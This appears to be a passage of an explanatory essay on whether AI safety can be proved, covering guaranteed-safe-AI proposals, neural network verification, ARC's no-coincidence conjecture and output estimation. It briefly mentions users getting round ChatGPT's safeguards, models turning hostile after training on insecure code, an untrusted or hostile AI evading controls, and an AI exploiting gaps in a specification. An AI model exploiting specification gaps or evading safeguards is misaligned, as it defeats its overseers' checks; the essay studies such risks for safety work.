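The choice of benchmarks can also decide which model wins, an effect Nguyen calls the "benchmark lottery". For example, if one model scores 80, 70 and 50 on three tests and another scores 70, 68 and 65, the first model's average is 6 points higher on the first two tests but 6.5 points lower on the last two.

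### Experiments run by AI

AI agents can now exceed Loosemore's schedule of 100 systems a week. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text has fallen, and then tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

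Karpathy left an agent working in this way for about two days on a model that he had already tuned by hand. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. With 700 attempts, some would probably have looked good by luck, so Karpathy tested the successful ones on a model with twice as many layers, and they worked there too. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

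Some of the gains came from correcting oversights. For example, the agent noticed that a missing multiplier was making the model's attention too diffuse. A researcher who had compared a new idea with the uncorrected model could have credited the idea with an improvement that came from compensating for the oversight.

Wilson's forecast about the designs was accurate in this case. The 700 versions were very similar, since each was a small edit to one transformer that people already had working. But he underestimated what such a search can achieve when a single number shows whether each small change helped. Loosemore wanted to compare the stability, motives and concepts of whole minds, and nobody has a similar number for those that an agent can measure in five minutes.

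## Whether safe behaviour can be proved

Tests show how a machine behaves only in the cases people try, and its makers may also want assurance about untested cases. In September 2005 Loosemore ruled out absolute guarantees for complex AI systems, though he said "other indications" of friendliness were a different matter. Two weeks later, Michael Wilson (2005) answered in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* that people could guarantee something important about a machine without predicting what it would do.

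### Limits instead of forecasts

Wilson wanted a proof only about the bounds on a machine's goals, so he was happy for the rest of its behaviour to be emergent. He agreed that a proof would be impossible if it required predicting much more than the goals.

A small program illustrates the difference. Suppose it controls a heater whose power p runs from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. Every minute the program computes another row of Rule 30, the automaton with no known shortcut. It sets s to 1 if the centre cell is live and to −1 if the cell is dead, then changes the power:

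p ← min(10, max(0, p + s))

Nobody knows a much faster way to find the power after a million minutes than to run the program. But it takes only a moment to prove that the power always stays between 0 and 10, because it starts in that range and the formula gives a new value in that range whatever s is. The proof doesn't depend on Rule 30, so it would still hold if the programmer replaced Rule 30 with a neural network.

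Programmers call such a property an invariant. This one is easy to prove because every new setting has to pass through the same limiter. Wilson also planned to choose a design that made the proof possible, by restricting how components could interact so that any combination of rational components was itself rational, in a technical sense he did not spell out. He thought verification was probably possible for designs with unlimited computing power. Whether any such design could run on a real computer was still an open question, and he knew of nobody else working on it.

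He still thought people could build AI without such a design, and that this AI would be dangerous. He wrote that he would sleep better if his way were the only way. Today's trained networks have no variable labelled "goal" that a programmer can keep between two limits, and training a model on insecure code can make it hostile in general. Wilson was right that unpredictable behaviour doesn't rule out guarantees, but nobody has shown how to put anything like the heater's limiter on a capable mind's goals.

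### A model, a specification and a verifier

The heater proof covers only a number inside a program, not the room, which may freeze if someone opens a window. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees that cover such effects. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least a bound on the probability that it won't.

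For the heater, the world model would include how quickly the room loses heat and how cold it can get outside. The specification might be that the room stays between 15 and 25 degrees. The verifier would have to cover every sequence of weather the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone is inadequate for powerful AI. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely and then become less safe because human drivers have got used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

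The proposal avoids Loosemore's objection in one respect, because nobody has to understand how the AI works inside as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable. But the surroundings of an AI that gives advice or trades in markets may also be complex in his sense, and the difficulty would then apply to the world model instead of the AI.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. An uninterpretable simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers can write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to produce a model of the world economy or an ecosystem.

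People are especially hard to model. One option is to require the proof to cover everything a person might do. For example, a proof for a delivery robot could assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, it has to keep more than a metre away from everyone. The guarantee would be sound, but the robot might never get across a busy square.

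Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is simply too complex to model well enough. Their first reply is that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, the formula gives 90% for 1,000 steps. For a machine that takes one step a second, the figure falls to about 0.02% after a day. The formula accounts for uncertainty, but it makes guarantees over long periods nearly useless unless the model is extremely good.

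They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if accurate models of the world are possible. This reply is weaker, because the AI's model might be as hard to interpret as the AI itself. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write down a world model, but its assumptions could still be false.

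### Objections from engineering

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his example, the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

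His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes.

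One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a much harder task than the one some advocates propose. These advocates want DNA machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can check an order against a list without simulating a human body. The correction is fair, but the narrower proof covers only dangers already on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to bound the risk from any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that goal.

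Steve Omohundro, who contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He wrote that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software when "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified". He was answering an objection he often hears, that the halting problem makes verification impossible. Wilson had made much the same argument in 2005. The argument is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every program.

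Another commenter, who also favours designing software for proof, raised a harder problem. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but the program might also send a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every way the program could harm anything else. The commenter knew of no technique that comes close, even though the example involves only software, which is much easier to model than biology.

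Omohundro then described the more limited aim of protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attack by AI. An untrusted AI could supply a design and a proof that the design meets a specification, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. Users would not need to predict the AI's behaviour or trust its motives. A third commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

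### What cheaper proofs change

Programmers seldom prove their software correct, partly because of the cost. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and others reported that they had verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, with a proof that took about 20 person-years. In his 2024 comments, Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. AI did at least that well, as the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows. If developers can pay for computing instead of years of skilled work, they can afford to verify much more of the software that matters.

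Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts were about the specification and the world model, and easier proofs help much less with those. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Such a gap is easy to spot in a sorting program, but "never cause harm" may have gaps that nobody notices. An AI that searches for any design that meets the specification may find them.

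World models have improved less clearly than proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI should learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that such a simplification introduces. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not make a model safe to use. For example, a driving model could be right 99.9% of the time but make most of its errors when a child runs into the road.

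Another plan is to replace a trained network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. His team then proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proof covers only the program, so it is useful only if people use the program or can show that the network behaves in the same way. Addition also has an exact specification, unlike most of what people ask language models to do.

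In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker argues that a field that built only such tools would lose out to developers of generally capable AI.

### Proofs about trained networks

People can already prove some things about trained networks directly, without translating them into code. A tiny network shows how. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let

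y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper limits shows only that y is at most 2. That bound is too loose because the two terms can't both be large at once. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound that holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If x is positive or zero, the second term is 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0, so y is again at most 1.

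The number of cases can double with each unit that might be on or off, so 300 such units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Modern tools calculate tighter limits and split into cases only where they have to. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a similar result for simplified forms of an AI verifying its own meaning. These results concern the worst case, which a designer may be able to avoid.

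An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests the tools on many kinds of networks. Christopher Brix and others report that eight teams took part in 2024, on 12 regular problem sets and eight extra ones. A long-standing set uses small networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for pilots, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A typical property to check is that the network never signals that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

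For image classifiers, the property usually checked is that the answer stays the same for any change to the pixels within a small limit. Many of these networks have up to a few million parameters. The competition has also included VGG-16, which has about 138 million, though some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a few pixels to vary.

These proofs count against a strong reading of Loosemore's premise. The networks were trained, and their parts are nonlinear and interdependent, yet people can prove facts about the whole that hold for infinitely many inputs. But large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16. The image proofs are also narrow. Each shows only that the network's answer is stable for images close to one picture, not that the network recognises ships.

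### Surprising behaviour and its reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that studies AI safety, wants something between a proof and a test. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are equally common in the long run, but if 3 made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into an exact conjecture about circuits.

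The circuits are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

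Some circuits do have no matches, for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short hint:

- For every circuit with no matches, some hint makes the program accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

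The hint doesn't have to be a proof, because the program may sometimes accept a circuit that does have a match. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The 99% version is open. ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. Under that assumption, refuting any of the stronger versions would also refute the weakened one.

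ARC cares about this because a trained network is also an outrageous coincidence, since its loss is far lower than random parameters would give. If the principle extends to networks, there is a checkable reason for that low loss, however tangled the parts are. Loosemore thought that regular behaviour could lack any derivation, but ARC takes the regularity itself as a sign that an explanation exists. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes this belief as at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's whole agenda, although ARC has not worked directly on the conjecture for a while.

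An explanation could exist and still be of little use to a designer. ARC thinks it might be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, and nobody could write it before training produced the network.

The same way of thinking also supports predictions about systems with no visible structure. In the first billion entries of Rule 30's centre column, the number of live cells is about 1.6 standard deviations from half, which would be unremarkable for fair coin tosses. Someone who knew of no reason for a bias would have predicted a roughly even split without a derivation, and would take a large bias as a sign of a pattern worth finding.

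### Estimates from the weights

ARC's more practical work compares the usual way of finding a network's average output, which is to run the network on many random inputs, with calculating the average from the parameters. For a single unit that outputs max(0, z), where z follows a standard bell curve, the average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

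Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this calculation to whole networks with random parameters. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out approximately how each layer changes it. They track the averages, how pairs of units vary together and, in the more elaborate versions, departures from the bell curve. This lets them estimate a particular network's average output without running any inputs through it. They prove that, for any fixed number of layers, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same average error once the layers are wide enough.

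In tests with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,700 runs of the network. A sample of 5,700 runs would almost always contain no such event, and a developer might conclude that it never happens. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why structure helps. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the chances to get one in 10¹⁸, while estimating the same probability by sampling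 would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

This comes close to the shortcut that Loosemore doubted. Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that calculation can match any method of estimation, as long as it can also use the history of how training or selection produced the parameters. They suggest testing this on, for example, the average behaviour of cellular automata. However, their results are estimates, and their theorem limits the error only on average over random networks. These results could give Loosemore's "other indications" of safety, but not an absolute guarantee.

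Depth is a serious obstacle. ARC and the competition site AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to find better methods, and the first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's summary of the published entries, reports that a basic version of the layer-by-layer calculation had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Small errors in the averages carried over from each layer to the next. The calculation was more useful as an aid to sampling, with a reported 2.4-fold improvement on new networks in one entry. The best-scoring entrants published nothing, so their methods may be different.

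AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio falls from 1/8 to 1/64, so the new networks should suit the method much better.

Trained networks are harder still, because training gives the parameters structure that the calculation doesn't allow for. Reading the finished parameters may not be enough to find that structure. As Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains, most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond which outputs the program gives for which inputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, a person could know every local rule and still have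 no practical way to derive the global behaviour.

ARC therefore plans to record a model's structure as it forms during training, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC admits in the overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good outcomes, which ARC calls the most neglected part of its agenda.
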